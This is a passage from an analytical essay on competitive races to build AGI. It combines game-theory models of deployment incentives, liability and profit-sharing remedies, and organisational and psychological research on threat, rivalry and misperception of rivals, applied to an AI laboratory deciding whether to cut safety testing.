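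Letting a rival see more can also create new risks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a world in which states deter one another's most dangerous projects by threatening sabotage. Weak security might help there by letting states spy on each other, but it would also make it easier to steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) expects reliable verification to calm a race as long as it shows that a rival is far from deployment, but once it shows that the rival is close, the side that is behind may rush out an unsafe system.

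### Does a shared disaster deter anyone?

Greater danger makes restraint easier in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models. Tan argues that it does nothing to deter players who are already racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy gets most of the prize if the system is safe, and both suffer equally if it is not. Their payoffs are

first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D

where V is the value of the prize, S is the share that goes to the loser, π is the probability that the system is safe, D is the cost of a disaster to each player, and I is the cost of deployment.

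The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. It creates a "suicide region", a range of prizes for which players deploy even though they expect a net loss. A worse disaster widens that range, because a player needs a larger prize to break even while the prize that triggers deployment stays the same.

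The next table tests the argument with a prize of 100, an 80 percent chance of safety, a deployment cost of 10 and a payoff of 0 for the loser. It adds an outcome that Tan's comparison leaves out, in which neither side deploys and both get 0. The last column shows how likely the rival must be to hold off before waiting is better than deploying.

| Cost of disaster to each player | Deploy first | Rival deploys first | Neither deploys | Chance of rival holding off that makes waiting better |
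|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | −40 | 0 | No chance is high enough |
| 400 | −10 | −80 | 0 | 88% |
| 4,000 | −730 | −800 | 0 | 9% |

As Tan says, deploying first is always 70 points better than letting the rival do so. But if a player waits, the rival may hold off too. If a disaster would lose the player 400 points, waiting is better when the rival is at least 88 percent likely to hold off. If it would lose the player 4,000 points, 9 percent is enough. The size of the loss has no effect on the choice only when the player is certain that the rival will deploy.

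*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, reaches a different conclusion from Tan's. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. According to Tan's summary, the report finds that restraint can become stable once the risk from misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of moving first. The same change happens in the table when the loss from the disaster exceeds 350. Deploying first is then worse than having nobody deploy, so a player who expects its rival to hold back has no reason to deploy first.

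Tan attributes the difference to timing. The RAND report describes a choice made before the race begins, while Tan's model describes a choice made when the opponent is already accelerating. The timing does differ, but a rival can be accelerating without being certain to deploy. A laboratory that has spent years catching up might still hold back an unsafe system if it thought others would too. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding shared, cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. High stakes can therefore support restraint, but only among players who think the others might hold off.

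Tan's result also requires both players to be equally safe. Suppose a player thinks its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 70 percent. If a disaster would lower its payoff by 400 points, going first is worth another 40 points to it. Tan calls this the saviour premium. It grows with the size of the disaster, so the people most afraid of AGI may be the most eager to build it first if they also distrust their rivals' precautions. By the same formula, a player who thinks its rival is the safer developer has a reason to let the rival go first.

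Some people hope that a limited disaster would serve as a warning and bring rivals together. Tan expects such a warning to change little unless it leads governments to change the payoffs, and thinks it could speed up the race if each side believed it was the safer one. But the table suggests that an accident could help if it convinced both players that a disaster would mean a loss of 4,000 instead of 400, because each would then need far less trust in the other before choosing to wait. It would still change nothing for a player who was certain the rival would deploy.

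### Making victory less valuable

Tan's remedies don't require the players to trust each other's restraint. One is private liability, which would require a developer to put down a deposit before deploying and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. Since only the first to deploy risks the deposit, its cost does not cancel out. In the example with a disaster cost of 400, a player without a deposit would deploy first for any prize above 12.5. A deposit of 100 raises that threshold to 37.5, and a deposit of 350 raises it to 100, the actual value of the prize.

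A deployer who counted both players' losses would require a prize of 212.5. To make a competitor equally cautious, the deposit would have to be 800, twice one player's loss from the disaster. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post such a sum against a global catastrophe, and recommends smaller deposits as a partial deterrent. In the calculation, a developer loses the deposit if its system is unsafe, but under the proposed rule it loses the deposit if the system is uncertified. These conditions are equivalent only if certificates reliably distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones.

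The other remedy is to share the prize through a windfall clause, an advance commitment to redistribute the profits from AGI. If the loser gets half, nobody gains by going first. In the example, giving the loser 44 percent removes the incentive to rush for a prize of 100. At 47 percent, the prize must be at least 212.5 to create an incentive to rush.

This brings back the problem of trust. Tan assumes that the first to build AGI could dominate its rivals, and a winner with that much power might refuse to share. Suppose a company would keep a promise to share 47 percent but thinks there is only an even chance that its rival would. The minimum prize that justifies going first then falls from 212.5 to 42.5, so racing for a prize of 100 makes sense again.

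A likely winner would therefore have to convince others in advance that it would keep its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies this problem for a state that is about to gain decisive power through AI and fears that a frightened rival will attack first. It models several kinds of costly signal, including commitments that would hurt the state if it broke them ("tying hands") and sacrifices made up front ("sunk costs"). These signals are meant to be credible because a state planning to dominate its rival would find them less worthwhile than one intending to show restraint. In Tan's example, a likely winner could make a profit-sharing promise more believable by placing assets under someone else's control before the race ended.

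### When a warning looks like a trick

In the models so far, both sides know how dangerous the technology is. In practice, one laboratory may discover a danger before the others and have to persuade them that it is real. Its rivals have reason to be suspicious, because a false alarm that made them pause would help the laboratory that raised it.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) describes two laboratories that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The paper describes a "hysteresis trap" in which the laboratories fear losing their position in the race, so they set too high a threshold of risk for taking action. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce coordinated action.

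An invented example shows how suspicion weakens a warning. A laboratory thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new training method is dangerous. An honest rival would always warn if the method were dangerous and would raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time if it were safe, while a manipulative rival would warn whatever it found. If the laboratory is sure that its rival is honest, a warning should raise its estimate of the danger from 20 to 83 percent. If it thinks the rival is equally likely to be honest or manipulative, the same warning should raise the estimate only to 32 percent. A laboratory that would pause at 50 percent will pause in the first case and continue in the second, and continuing is a reasonable response if its doubt about the rival is reasonable.

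A laboratory that expects disbelief may be tempted to publish only its most alarming results to make a danger look worse. In the early-warning model, such selective disclosure can undermine trust in shared evidence. Talk of a race may add to the suspicion. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports the argument that the race narrative creates international mistrust and undermines opportunities to cooperate on AI.

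According to the early-warning model, a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. A laboratory could help others try to reproduce its finding by sharing its test methods and the results that count against its warning. This may work better between close competitors than between a leader and a distant follower, because the follower may have no model capable enough to show the dangerous behaviour. But close competitors also have the most to lose from a pause that only one of them observes, so they need a way to check each other's response as well as the warning.

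## Does a threat to survival make organisations take more risks or fewer?

In the race models, a firm that grows more afraid of a rival revises its estimates but still calculates as well as before. Fear can also change which information people look at, whom they consult and which outcome they try to avoid. Organisational researchers have two established lines of theory about these effects, and they make opposite predictions for a company doing badly.

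### Rigidity or a gamble

In 1981, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed that organisations under threat tend to consider less information, centralise control and fall back on familiar responses, which they called threat rigidity. According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of their paper, when a group faces an outside threat and believes it can win, its members rally behind their leaders, ignore unusual solutions and play down dissent, and decisions move up the hierarchy. If members blame the group's own failings or expect to lose, the predicted effect is the reverse, with leaders losing support, dissent appearing and control loosening. On this account, a safety engineer's objection is most likely to be ignored in a race that colleagues think they can win.

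Staw and his colleagues built the theory from existing research on stressed individuals, cohesive groups and organisations in crisis. Much of the evidence on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s, and they acknowledged that the studies used different ideas of threat and control. In their view, rigidity can help when conditions are changing gradually, because a response that worked before may still be the right one, but it makes matters worse when conditions have changed so much that past experience no longer applies.

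The opposite prediction starts from the aspiration level, the performance an organisation regards as satisfactory, which it often sets by its own past or by its competitors. In the behavioural theory of the firm, which Cyert and March published in 1963, managers who fall short of this level look for remedies and accept more risk. Many researchers support this prediction with prospect theory, a psychological account of choice that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they avoid gambles over gains but accept them over losses. Someone who would take a certain 50 dollars over an even chance of 100 might also take an even chance of losing 100 over a certain loss of 50. If a company treats its target as the reference point, the theory predicts that it will gamble after missing the target.

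### A theory of individuals applied to firms

Bromiley and Rau (2022), in *Some Problems in Using Prospect Theory to Explain Strategic Management Issues*, object that prospect theory does not support such a general prediction. Kahneman and Tversky described individuals choosing between two clear options with stated probabilities. A company's decision usually involves many people, who may have different reference points, and its managers seldom have reliable probabilities. Nobody can tell the executives of an AI laboratory the odds of a disaster, for example.

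Even individuals don't always find a gamble attractive when they are below their reference point. The usual prediction that they will seek risk holds when every possible outcome lies below that point and fairly near it. Far from the reference point, people should become almost indifferent to risk. When a gamble could end on either side, people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, which can put them off the gamble.

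An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the strength of a feeling grows with the square root of a gain or loss, and losses count double. For a company 100 points below its target, staying there feels like −20. A 50/50 gamble between reaching the target and falling 200 points short feels like −14, so the company gambles. For a company only 4 points below its target, staying there feels like −4. A 50/50 gamble between ending 92 points above the target and 100 points below it has the same average result but feels like −5, so the company declines it despite having missed its target.

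Bromiley and Rau examined 21 of the most cited strategy studies that rely on the theory, and found that those which considered the range of outcomes mostly considered only the simplest case. They criticise the reasoning behind the predictions. Struggling companies may still gamble, but researchers need a better explanation of when they do.

### The target and the point of failure

After studying how managers think about risk, James March and Zur Shapira proposed that managers shift their attention between the aspiration level, which is their target for performance, and the survival point, the level of performance at which the organisation fails. In a poor year, managers who are thinking about the target see a gap that a bold move could close, while those thinking about survival see a step towards failure and avoid anything that might bring it closer.

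*Less Likely to Fail* (Audia and Greve, 2006) added the prediction that managers watch whichever is nearer, their target or failure. A company with large reserves is further from failure because it can survive more bad years. In the invented example below, a company needs 100 points to reach its target. A careful plan is certain to earn 60, and a bold plan is equally likely to earn 120 or nothing.

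| Minimum needed to survive | Careful plan | Bold plan |
|---|---|---|
| −50 (large reserves) | Survives but misses target | Survives, with a 50% chance of reaching target |
| 40 (small reserves) | Survives but misses target | 50% chance of reaching target, 50% chance of failing |
| 80 (careful plan is fatal) | Fails | 50% chance of reaching target, 50% chance of failing |

Managers who care only about the target choose the bold plan in every row. Managers who care only about survival have no preference in the first row, choose the careful plan in the second and the bold one in the third. Audia and Greve's predictions cover companies like those in the first two rows, whose performance is still above the survival point.

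Leaders who believe a rival will ruin them unless they move quickly may see a cautious plan as fatal, so a strong desire to survive favours taking the risk. If they are wrong and the company could survive in second place, the same desire is a reason to be careful. A threat to survival can therefore make organisations take more risks or fewer, even when their leaders all put survival first, depending largely on whether those leaders believe the company would survive the careful plan.

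### Eleven shipbuilders

Audia and Greve found only six studies from before 2006 in which missing a performance target affected how much risk companies took. Companies took more risks in four of the studies and fewer in the other two.

Their own study followed 11 listed Japanese shipbuilders from 1974 to 1995, giving 178 yearly observations. They treated factory expansion as the risky choice because demand for ships fluctuates sharply and specialised machinery is hard to dispose of. They compared each firm's profitability with its own recent record and with the other firms' average that year, then tested whether large and small firms responded differently when profitability fell short.

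Small firms became more cautious as performance fell further below their own past level, while the largest firms expanded. Audia and Greve estimate that a further fall of 10 percentage points in return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital) was associated with about 7 percent less machinery at the smallest firm and about 31 percent more at the largest. The smallest had fewer than 600 employees, and the largest, Mitsubishi, had about 78,000. The estimates take cash flow into account, so a shortage of money is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Audia and Greve also found that expansion strained the finances of small firms but not large ones, so managers of small firms had good reason to be afraid.

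The firm size at which caution gives way to boldness is uncertain. The coefficients put it at about 1,600 employees for machinery, but at about 6,600 for a broader measure that also covers other property and staff. When Audia and Greve combined the broader measure with return on assets, they could not distinguish the largest firms' response from no response. On the broader measure, large firms also expanded less than small ones at any given level of performance, which Audia and Greve attribute to slow procedures and multiple approvals.

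Audia and Greve found that firms responded to falling below their own past performance, but they found no significant effect of falling below the industry average, which may be the most important result for the question of rivals. They suggest that managers thought their shipyards too different from one another to compare. Greve had earlier found strong effects of such comparisons among radio stations, which resemble each other more. AI laboratories that publish scores on the same tests may be closer to the radio stations, though that is a guess from one feature of the industry.

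The study supports March and Shapira's account, but it covers few firms and one kind of decision. It also looks at how firms respond to a bad year rather than to a hostile competitor. When a shipbuilder expands at the wrong time, its own investors and workers bear most of the loss, whereas an AI laboratory that skips tests can endanger outsiders.

### Losing money and losing control

The type of threat may matter as much as the size of the company. In *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* (2001), Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber distinguished the threats that matter in prospect theory from those that matter in threat rigidity. They compared a model in which threats and opportunities lead directly to different actions with one in which an organisation's characteristics alter its response. Threats, but not opportunities, had the effects that earlier research predicted,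 both directly and in combination with those characteristics.

In *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*, George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006) argue that an organisation's response depends on whether it stands to lose resources or control. Drawing on prospect theory, whose original experiments involved losses of money or lives, they predict that organisations facing a loss of resources will try something unconventional. One of their examples is a university that adopted new budgeting practices when its funding was at risk. They predict that leaders who feel unable to control events will keep to accepted practice, in line with threat rigidity.

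Managers often perceive both kinds of loss together. In the studies that George and colleagues review, the two perceptions had correlations of 0.50 to 0.56, so in many cases managers saw one without the other. March and Shapira's interviewees approved of taking risks after missing a target, but they were also more willing to take risks when they had enough assets to feel in control of the company's future. Without that feeling, risk-taking seemed like gambling to them.

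This suggests that an AI laboratory's response to a threat could depend on how its leaders describe it. "We are losing customers" describes a loss of resources and might prompt a new product. Leaders who say "they will decide our future" are describing a loss of control, which might make managers hold more firmly to existing plans. Claims that a rival could win permanently combine the two. George and colleagues expect leaders who are unsure which threat they face to respond to both, with a mixture of symbolic and substantive actions that may not be consistent with each other.

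Recent experimental evidence is no more settled. *Opportunities, Threats, and Strategic Choice* (2025) reports an online experiment in which 95 managers of Norwegian firms chose between leaving their business model alone and changing it under different levels of risk. They took more risks when the scenario offered gains than when it involved losses, as threat rigidity predicts. But the experiment adapted its questions from a study by Saebi and colleagues that had used a survey of Norwegian firms after the financial crisis and found that firms were more likely to change their business models when they perceived a threat. Managers in the experiment made hypothetical choices about units of money, whereas firms in the survey reported what they had done in a real crisis, and neither study isolated a threat to survival.

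*Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than forty years of research on threat rigidity and finds the idea popular but underdeveloped. Many scholars had used it without keeping to its assumptions. The review calls for clearer evidence about which threats produce rigid responses and under what conditions, and for better ways to trace the effects over time and between individuals, groups and organisations. It is plausible to expect a frightened company to fall back on familiar responses, but researchers cannot yet say with confidence which companies will do so or when it will hurt them.

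### When the competitor is a rival

So far this section has considered only how a competitor might affect a company's results. Gavin Kilduff and several co-authors study how the competitor's identity also matters. *Whatever it takes* (Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues, 2016) defines rivalry as a relationship that raises the psychological stakes of competing with someone, whatever the material stakes. Ordinary competitors need only want the same thing and may be strangers, whereas rivalry, which can be one-sided, tends to grow between similar, evenly matched opponents who have competed many times.

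*Going for It on Fourth Down* (To, Kilduff and colleagues, 2018) found that professional American football teams took more risks against major rivals over nine seasons. The researchers had noted that rivalry might instead make people more cautious, since losing to a rival threatens their self-esteem. After a touchdown, a team can kick for one point, which almost always works, or try for two, which works slightly less than half the time. Teams tried for two 6.7 percent of the time against major rivals and 4.9 percent against others. On fourth down, the last of the attempts a team gets to advance, they risked losing the ball 13.0 percent of the time against major rivals and 12.1 percent against others. The risky plays succeeded no more often against rivals. The differences in risk-taking are small, and they are statistically significant only in analyses that account for differences between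 teams and years.

A laboratory experiment provides stronger evidence of cause. To and colleagues analysed data from 137 University of Arizona students, chosen for their strong feelings about a rival university. Each student played a card game against an actor wearing a hat from either that rival or a university that Arizona students hardly regard as one. Thirty of the 32 cards earned 10 points each, and the other two wiped out the points from that round. Students could stop turning over cards whenever they liked. Those facing the supposed rival turned over about 20 cards a round and the others about 17, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations, which is usually considered medium to large. The students facing the rival also had a larger rise in heart rate and thought more about what they could gain, and both helped to explain the extra risk they took.

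Under the game's rules, stopping after 10 or 11 cards gives the highest expected score, about 47 points. Stopping after 17 gives 36, and stopping after 20 gives 27. If the students wanted points, both groups stopped too late, and having a rival made them stop even later. The comparison is inexact because the researchers had arranged the cards so that most rounds seemed safe, and a one-dollar prize for the higher total could reward some gambling. But both groups had the same cards and prize, so these don't explain why students took more risk against the rival.

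Rivalry can also make people behave less ethically. In 2,788 matches in Italy's top football league, Kilduff and colleagues found that referees showed an average of 6.0 yellow cards, given for moderate offences, when the teams came from the same city and 4.3 when they did not. Referees might be stricter in such matches, so the researchers also ran experiments. In one, students at Ohio State University could mislead a partner to earn 80 cents instead of 40. Half did so when they thought the partner was from the University of Michigan, their main rival, compared with 12 percent when they thought the partner was from another university. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for dislike and for how high students thought the material stakes were.

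In another experiment, people played car dealers negotiating over used equipment. When the other dealer was a long-standing rival, 56 percent were deceptive about a competing offer, compared with 33 percent when the other dealer was a newcomer. Most of the increase came from less direct deception, such as calling the existing offer very generous, claiming to have several offers or overstating the amount without giving a figure. Lies that gave a false figure were about equally common in both groups. A company behaving similarly might exaggerate its safety claims without giving a number, which is harder to disprove than a false test score.

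Rivalry has benefits too. In strategy+business' *The Upsides and Dark Sides of Rivalry*, Kilduff said that runners averaged 5 seconds a kilometre faster when competing against a rival. Firms that compete with each other in many markets also sometimes hold back because they fear retaliation.

None of these students or teams faced ruin, so the studies provide little evidence about threats to survival. They do suggest that rivalry may also contribute to risky decisions that leaders explain as a matter of survival. Leading AI laboratories are similar, closely matched and in constant competition, and these conditions produce rivalry. If an executive would take a larger risk to beat a familiar competitor than to beat an equally capable and hostile stranger, the danger to the company cannot explain the difference. A distant competitor can also be a real threat without arousing much rivalry.

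### Familiar methods, greater danger

Threat rigidity concerns how far people depart from what they already do, and Audia and Greve studied financial risk to the company. The speed-safety trade-off involves a different risk, which is harm to people outside the company. A frightened laboratory might abandon an experimental product and release its existing model early, which would be commercially cautious but more dangerous for everyone else.

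*Unbundling The Structure of Inertia*, a study of newspapers responding to digital media, provides part of an explanation. Perceiving a strong outside threat helped newspapers change what they invested in but made them more rigid in how they used their resources. As a result, they could commit new resources to the problem while still relying on old routines.

Such rigidity could make an AI laboratory less safe, but this is an inference, because none of the studies above tested whether people under threat sped up in familiar ways and dropped safety checks. If a laboratory learned that a rival was close, its leaders might use the methods they already know for going faster, such as giving the training run more chips, moving engineers to the release team and shortening the final stage, which is testing. Cutting the tests would raise the chance of disaster from 2 to 5 percent, on the figures used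 earlier for the laboratory that wanted two more months of testing.

Centralised control would make the danger harder to notice, because the few people making the decision may not include those who know what the missing tests were meant to find. Past success could also make the shortcut seem safe. If each untested release has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, a laboratory has a 60 percent chance of making ten such releases without one. After that, its staff may regard the shorter schedule as normal and return to it under the next threat.

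The effect of rigidity on safety depends on which response is familiar. If staff have followed a fixed testing procedure for years, and no one can release a model without completing it, rigidity could protect the tests because staff would refuse to change them. An equally rigid laboratory facing the same rival could cut its tests short if that is its usual response to pressure.

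## Why do leaders misjudge how strong and hostile their rivals are?

Small errors in judging a rival could lead the laboratory that wanted two more months of testing to the wrong decision if the errors all exaggerated the threat or all understated it. Random errors would often cancel out, since an executive who overrated a rival's skill might underrate its hostility. Research in international relations and psychology suggests several reasons why leaders might tend to exaggerate the danger. The evidence for some of these reasons is weak, and leaders have also made disastrous mistakes by underestimating threats.

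### One arms purchase, two diagnoses

Suppose a country buys 200 tanks because it fears its neighbour. The neighbour sees only that the tanks could cross its border, so it buys 200 of its own. Both have spent money and neither is safer. This is a security dilemma, in which one side's defensive measures make the other less secure and prompt it to respond in kind. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, an assessment of the political scientist Robert Jervis's work, describes how the dilemma can lead even states with compatible goals into competition and war. This can happen even if neither side misjudges the other. As NonZero Newsletter explains, a country may know that its neighbour is peaceful today but be unsure how long that will last.

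Leaders can judge the same neighbour in opposite ways. Supporters of deterrence see an aggressor that will back down if it meets firmness, so they recommend more tanks. Supporters of the spiral model think the neighbour is already frightened and that more tanks would frighten it further. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) argued that supporters of the two views during the Cold War differed mainly in how they saw Soviet intentions, not in their values or methods. He complained that the spiral theorists assumed the Soviet Union was basically satisfied with the existing order but offered little evidence for it.

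The neighbour's purchase of tanks cannot settle whether it is ambitious or afraid, because each camp takes the purchase as proof of its own view. If the neighbour had bought nothing, the first camp could say that firmness had worked, and the second that the neighbour had never meant to attack. Suppose a leader considers the two explanations equally likely, and thinks that an aggressor and a frightened neighbour would each buy tanks 90 percent of the time. After seeing the purchase, the leader should still put the chance that the neighbour is an aggressor at 50 percent.

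Jervis thought that people often count evidence as support for their own view without noticing that it fits another view equally well. In 1940, the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. The ships were on their way to invade Norway, but the British and Norwegians expected them to break out into the Atlantic. A breakout would have required the same course at first, so they took the course as confirmation.

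Evidence is more useful when it fits only one explanation of a rival's behaviour. Hitler's demands for German-speaking areas fit either limited or unlimited aims, but his takeover of Czechoslovakia did not fit a wish only to unite Germans, and it convinced the appeasers that they had to stop him. Weapons can sometimes provide such evidence. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argued that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Suppose an aggressor would build fixed fortifications 20 percent of the time and a frightened neighbour 80 percent. A leader who thought aggression 50 percent likely should lower that estimate to 20 percent after seeing them. A rival laboratory's order for more chips is more ambiguous, because chips can serve safety research as well as faster progress.

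### Blaming motives instead of circumstances

Jervis suggested that when another state does something unwelcome, leaders tend to attribute it to that state's motives and overlook the possibility that it is reacting to something they did. They know they mean no harm and assume others know it too. In 1907 Sanderson, a former senior official at the British Foreign Office, wrote that foreigners who read the British press must picture the empire as a giant sprawled across the globe, screaming whenever anyone came near. Few British people could believe that others saw them this way.

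In *The Sinister Attribution Error*, Kramer (1994) tested a similar tendency inside organisations. He asked 204 business students to imagine eight incidents in which a fellow student might have wronged them. For each incident, they rated the likelihood of a personal explanation and an innocent one on a seven-point scale. First-year students rated the personal explanation 3.92 on average when the offender was a second-year and 3.33 when the offender was another first-year. Second-year students gave about the same rating in both cases (3.45 and 3.43). Kramer attributes the difference to newcomers' insecurity about their standing. Every group still considered the innocent explanation more likely.

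In his second experiment, 56 students watched a dot of light on a screen in a dark room. They believed that each of six players could use a joystick to pull the dot towards their own part of the screen and so earn money at the others' expense. They had heard that the computer would sometimes move the dot at random. In fact, the joysticks did nothing and the dot never moved, though eye movements made it seem to drift. Half the students thought a camera was recording them. During a break, half wrote about the other players' motives, and the rest wrote about their experience with computers.

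Nobody had cheated, but students with neither the camera nor the question about motives reported an average of 35 instances of cheating. The averages in the other three groups ranged from 53 to 64. Writing about motives also made students more confident in their judgements (5.10 out of 7, compared with 4.46).

The experiment is weak evidence about executives because each group had only 14 students, with a few dollars at stake. Kramer also thought that dwelling on motives might increase trust between people who already trusted each other. But if the result applies to companies, a long meeting about a rival's intentions could make executives more certain of their suspicions without giving them any new information. In four later experiments, reported in *Deliberative and Automatic Bases of Suspicion* (2007), shoppers made the same error, reacting to flattery more negatively than the situation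 warranted.

Whether this kind of suspicion leads to retaliation is less clear. FORRT's *Emotional and behavioral reactions to social undermining*, an entry in a register of replications, describes a 2026 repeat of a 2009 study that had linked perceived malice to revenge. The new study found an effect in the same direction that narrowly missed statistical significance.

### Seeing a divided rival as united

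Leaders see the arguments and accidents behind their own side's policies, but they see only the final policies of their rivals. Jervis thought this leads them to see rivals as more centralised and coordinated than they are. In the late 1880s, for example, Germany and the United States were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents there behaved provocatively. Each government assumed that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents represented official policy, so both grew more suspicious.

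The mistake can also come from talking to too few people. In 1918, Allied governments wrongly believed that Japan was preparing to act in Siberia without American consent, because their ambassadors had spoken mostly to the foreign minister, who was in the minority that favoured doing so. Jervis supports his hypothesis with cases like these and with observations from other fields, such as that Democrats and Republicans in the US House of Representatives each tended to see the other party as more disciplined. He does not measure how often leaders make the mistake or how large it is.

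If a rival's chief executive promises to win at any cost, an observer who thinks the company is united will treat the promise as the company's plan. But the safety staff may be arguing for a delay, and the finance department may not have approved the money.

### Mistaking ambition for achievement

A rival's announced goal can also make it seem stronger than it is, as when Soviet boasts about missiles misled American officials in the 1950s. Rivals announce projects that will fail as well as ones that will succeed, so this error would follow from Jervis's point about evidence that fits two views, though he did not test it.

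Suppose one in ten projects succeeds. Every successful project begins with a bold announcement, but so do 80 percent of the failures. An announcement should therefore raise the estimated chance of success only from 10 to 12 percent. A working demonstration that every successful project but only 5 percent of the failures could produce should raise it from 10 to 69 percent. An executive who treats the announcement like the demonstration will greatly overestimate the rival's chance of success.

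Perceived strength may make a rival seem more hostile. In the research covered by FORRT's *If looks could kill*, people judged someone to be angrier when that person was pictured holding an everyday object that could serve as a weapon. A 2025 replication found the same effect, though FORRT classes its overall outcome as mixed. Judging a face is very different from judging a company, but if the same effect occurs with companies, leaders who overestimate a rival's capability would also see it as more hostile.

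### Rewards for raising the alarm

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports. It can be deliberate, but it can also result from a sensible response to incentives. Suppose an analyst's superiors will blame her ten times as much for missing a real threat as for raising a false alarm. She protects her career by warning whenever the chance of a threat is above one in eleven. If her superiors assume that a warning means the threat is more likely than not, they will overreact even though she has said nothing false. They could avoid this by asking her for a probability.

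Jervis offers some support for a related explanation, that certain officials consider it their duty to suspect other states. He cites an experiment by Hans Toch and Richard Schulte, who showed ambiguous pictures to police students. Advanced students saw more violence in them than beginners did. Nobody could say which group saw the pictures more accurately, and the experiment measured the effect of training, not rewards. Jervis thought experienced diplomats were similarly quick to see aggression. That makes them less likely to miss an aggressor but more likely to mistake a peaceful state for one, as he thought British officials did with Germany before the First World War.

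Jervis suggests that the demands of political leadership can cause leaders to voice fewer doubts than they have. If they repeat a warning with more certainty than they feel, listeners who take that confidence as independent evidence count the same warning twice.

### Do people imagine stronger enemies when they lose control?

Another explanation is that people are uncomfortable with dangers they can't control. The anthropologist Ernest Becker argued that it is less frightening to blame a powerful enemy than to accept that events are chaotic. Pacific Standard's *The Comforting Notion of an All-Powerful Enemy* explains that this is because people can analyse an enemy and perhaps defeat it. *An Existential Function of Enemyship* (Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild, 2010) tested the idea. In one study, people who generally felt little control over their lives attributed more influence to a personal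 enemy after being reminded of outside hazards. In another, threatening people's sense of control over such hazards strengthened their belief in a political enemy's power to conspire.

Later tests of related ideas have found little support for them. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, ran six online experiments and found no effect of control on conspiracy beliefs. In the first, 272 people wrote about a situation they could not control, one they controlled completely, or their dinner. The no-control group scored 3.66 out of 7 for conspiracy beliefs, slightly below the other groups' 3.84 and 3.99. People who generally felt less control did believe more in conspiracies, but this correlation doesn't show which causes which. *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?* cites a meta-analysis in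 which manipulating control had a small effect on belief in specific conspiracies and no effect on more general measures of conspiracy belief.

These results do not directly refute Sullivan and colleagues, because a conspiracy theory is different from an inflated view of a known enemy. FORRT's *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, a list of replications of that journal's findings, does not include their experiments. It does include a failed replication of a 2008 study of whether people who lack control turn to God and government for support. Restoring control may not help either. FORRT's *Taking Back Control* records a 2025 attempt that failed to show that affirming people's control increases trust among those especially sensitive to being exploited. The idea that executives exaggerate a rival because they feel unable to control AI is therefore a guess, with much less support than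 Kramer's finding about dwelling on motives.

### When is it reasonable to prepare for the worst?

Jervis had the impression that leaders wrongly suspect others of planning major hostile acts more often than they overlook a real aggressor. One reason is that they think it safer to assume hostility when in doubt. He did not count cases, and counting would be difficult, because a correct warning would look like a false alarm if it led the state to deter the attack. In *War and Misperception* (1988), he concluded that no definitive judgement was possible about how misperception affects war.

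Suspicion can also be correct. Jervis wrote in *Psychology and Security* that a more conciliatory American policy might have eased the Cold War for a time, but that Soviet leaders would still have tried to expand their influence. Rivals hide their plans, and Germany and Japan sometimes misinformed even their own ambassadors to better deceive their enemies. Leaders therefore have to act on ambiguous evidence, which may support the wrong view as strongly as the right one. Jervis notes that Churchill, who was right about Hitler, was no more open-minded than Neville Chamberlain, since both men fitted each Nazi action into what they already believed.

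Preparing for one threat can leave people exposed to another. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, officials in Washington told General Short, an army commander there, to expect "hostile action". They meant an attack from outside, but Short thought they meant sabotage, which was the main worry at Pearl Harbor.

A leader who knows that people tend to exaggerate threats may still have good reason to prepare for an unlikely one, if missing it would be much worse than a false alarm. For example, if the laboratory's rival used the two months to finish first, the laboratory would suffer 40 points of expected harm (a loss of 50 points with an 80 percent chance of being permanent). Skipping the tests would prevent that but add 3 points of expected harm from accidents. The table uses invented figures to compare this with other responses. The laboratory incurs the harm in the second column whether or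 not the threat is real.

| Response | Cost, wasted in a false alarm | Harm prevented if the threat is real | Chance of a real threat that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the model better against theft | 0.2 | 10 | Above 2% |
| Skip the tests, while the rival keeps its own | 3 | 40 | Above 7.5% |
| Skip the tests, and the rival skips its own too | 6 | 40 | Above 15% |
| Skip the tests, and the rival skips its own and still finishes first half the time | 6 | 20 | Above 30% |

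The executives first put the chance of a real threat at 20 percent (an 80 percent chance that the rival was capable, multiplied by a 25 percent chance that it was close). At that level, the first three responses are reasonable. The fourth does more harm than good, because the rival's reaction doubles the danger of an accident and halves the protection. The analysts' report on the rival's chips supports a figure of 4 percent, at which only better protection against theft is worthwhile. Even a faint suspicion justifies that protection, because it is cheap and does not make an accident more likely.

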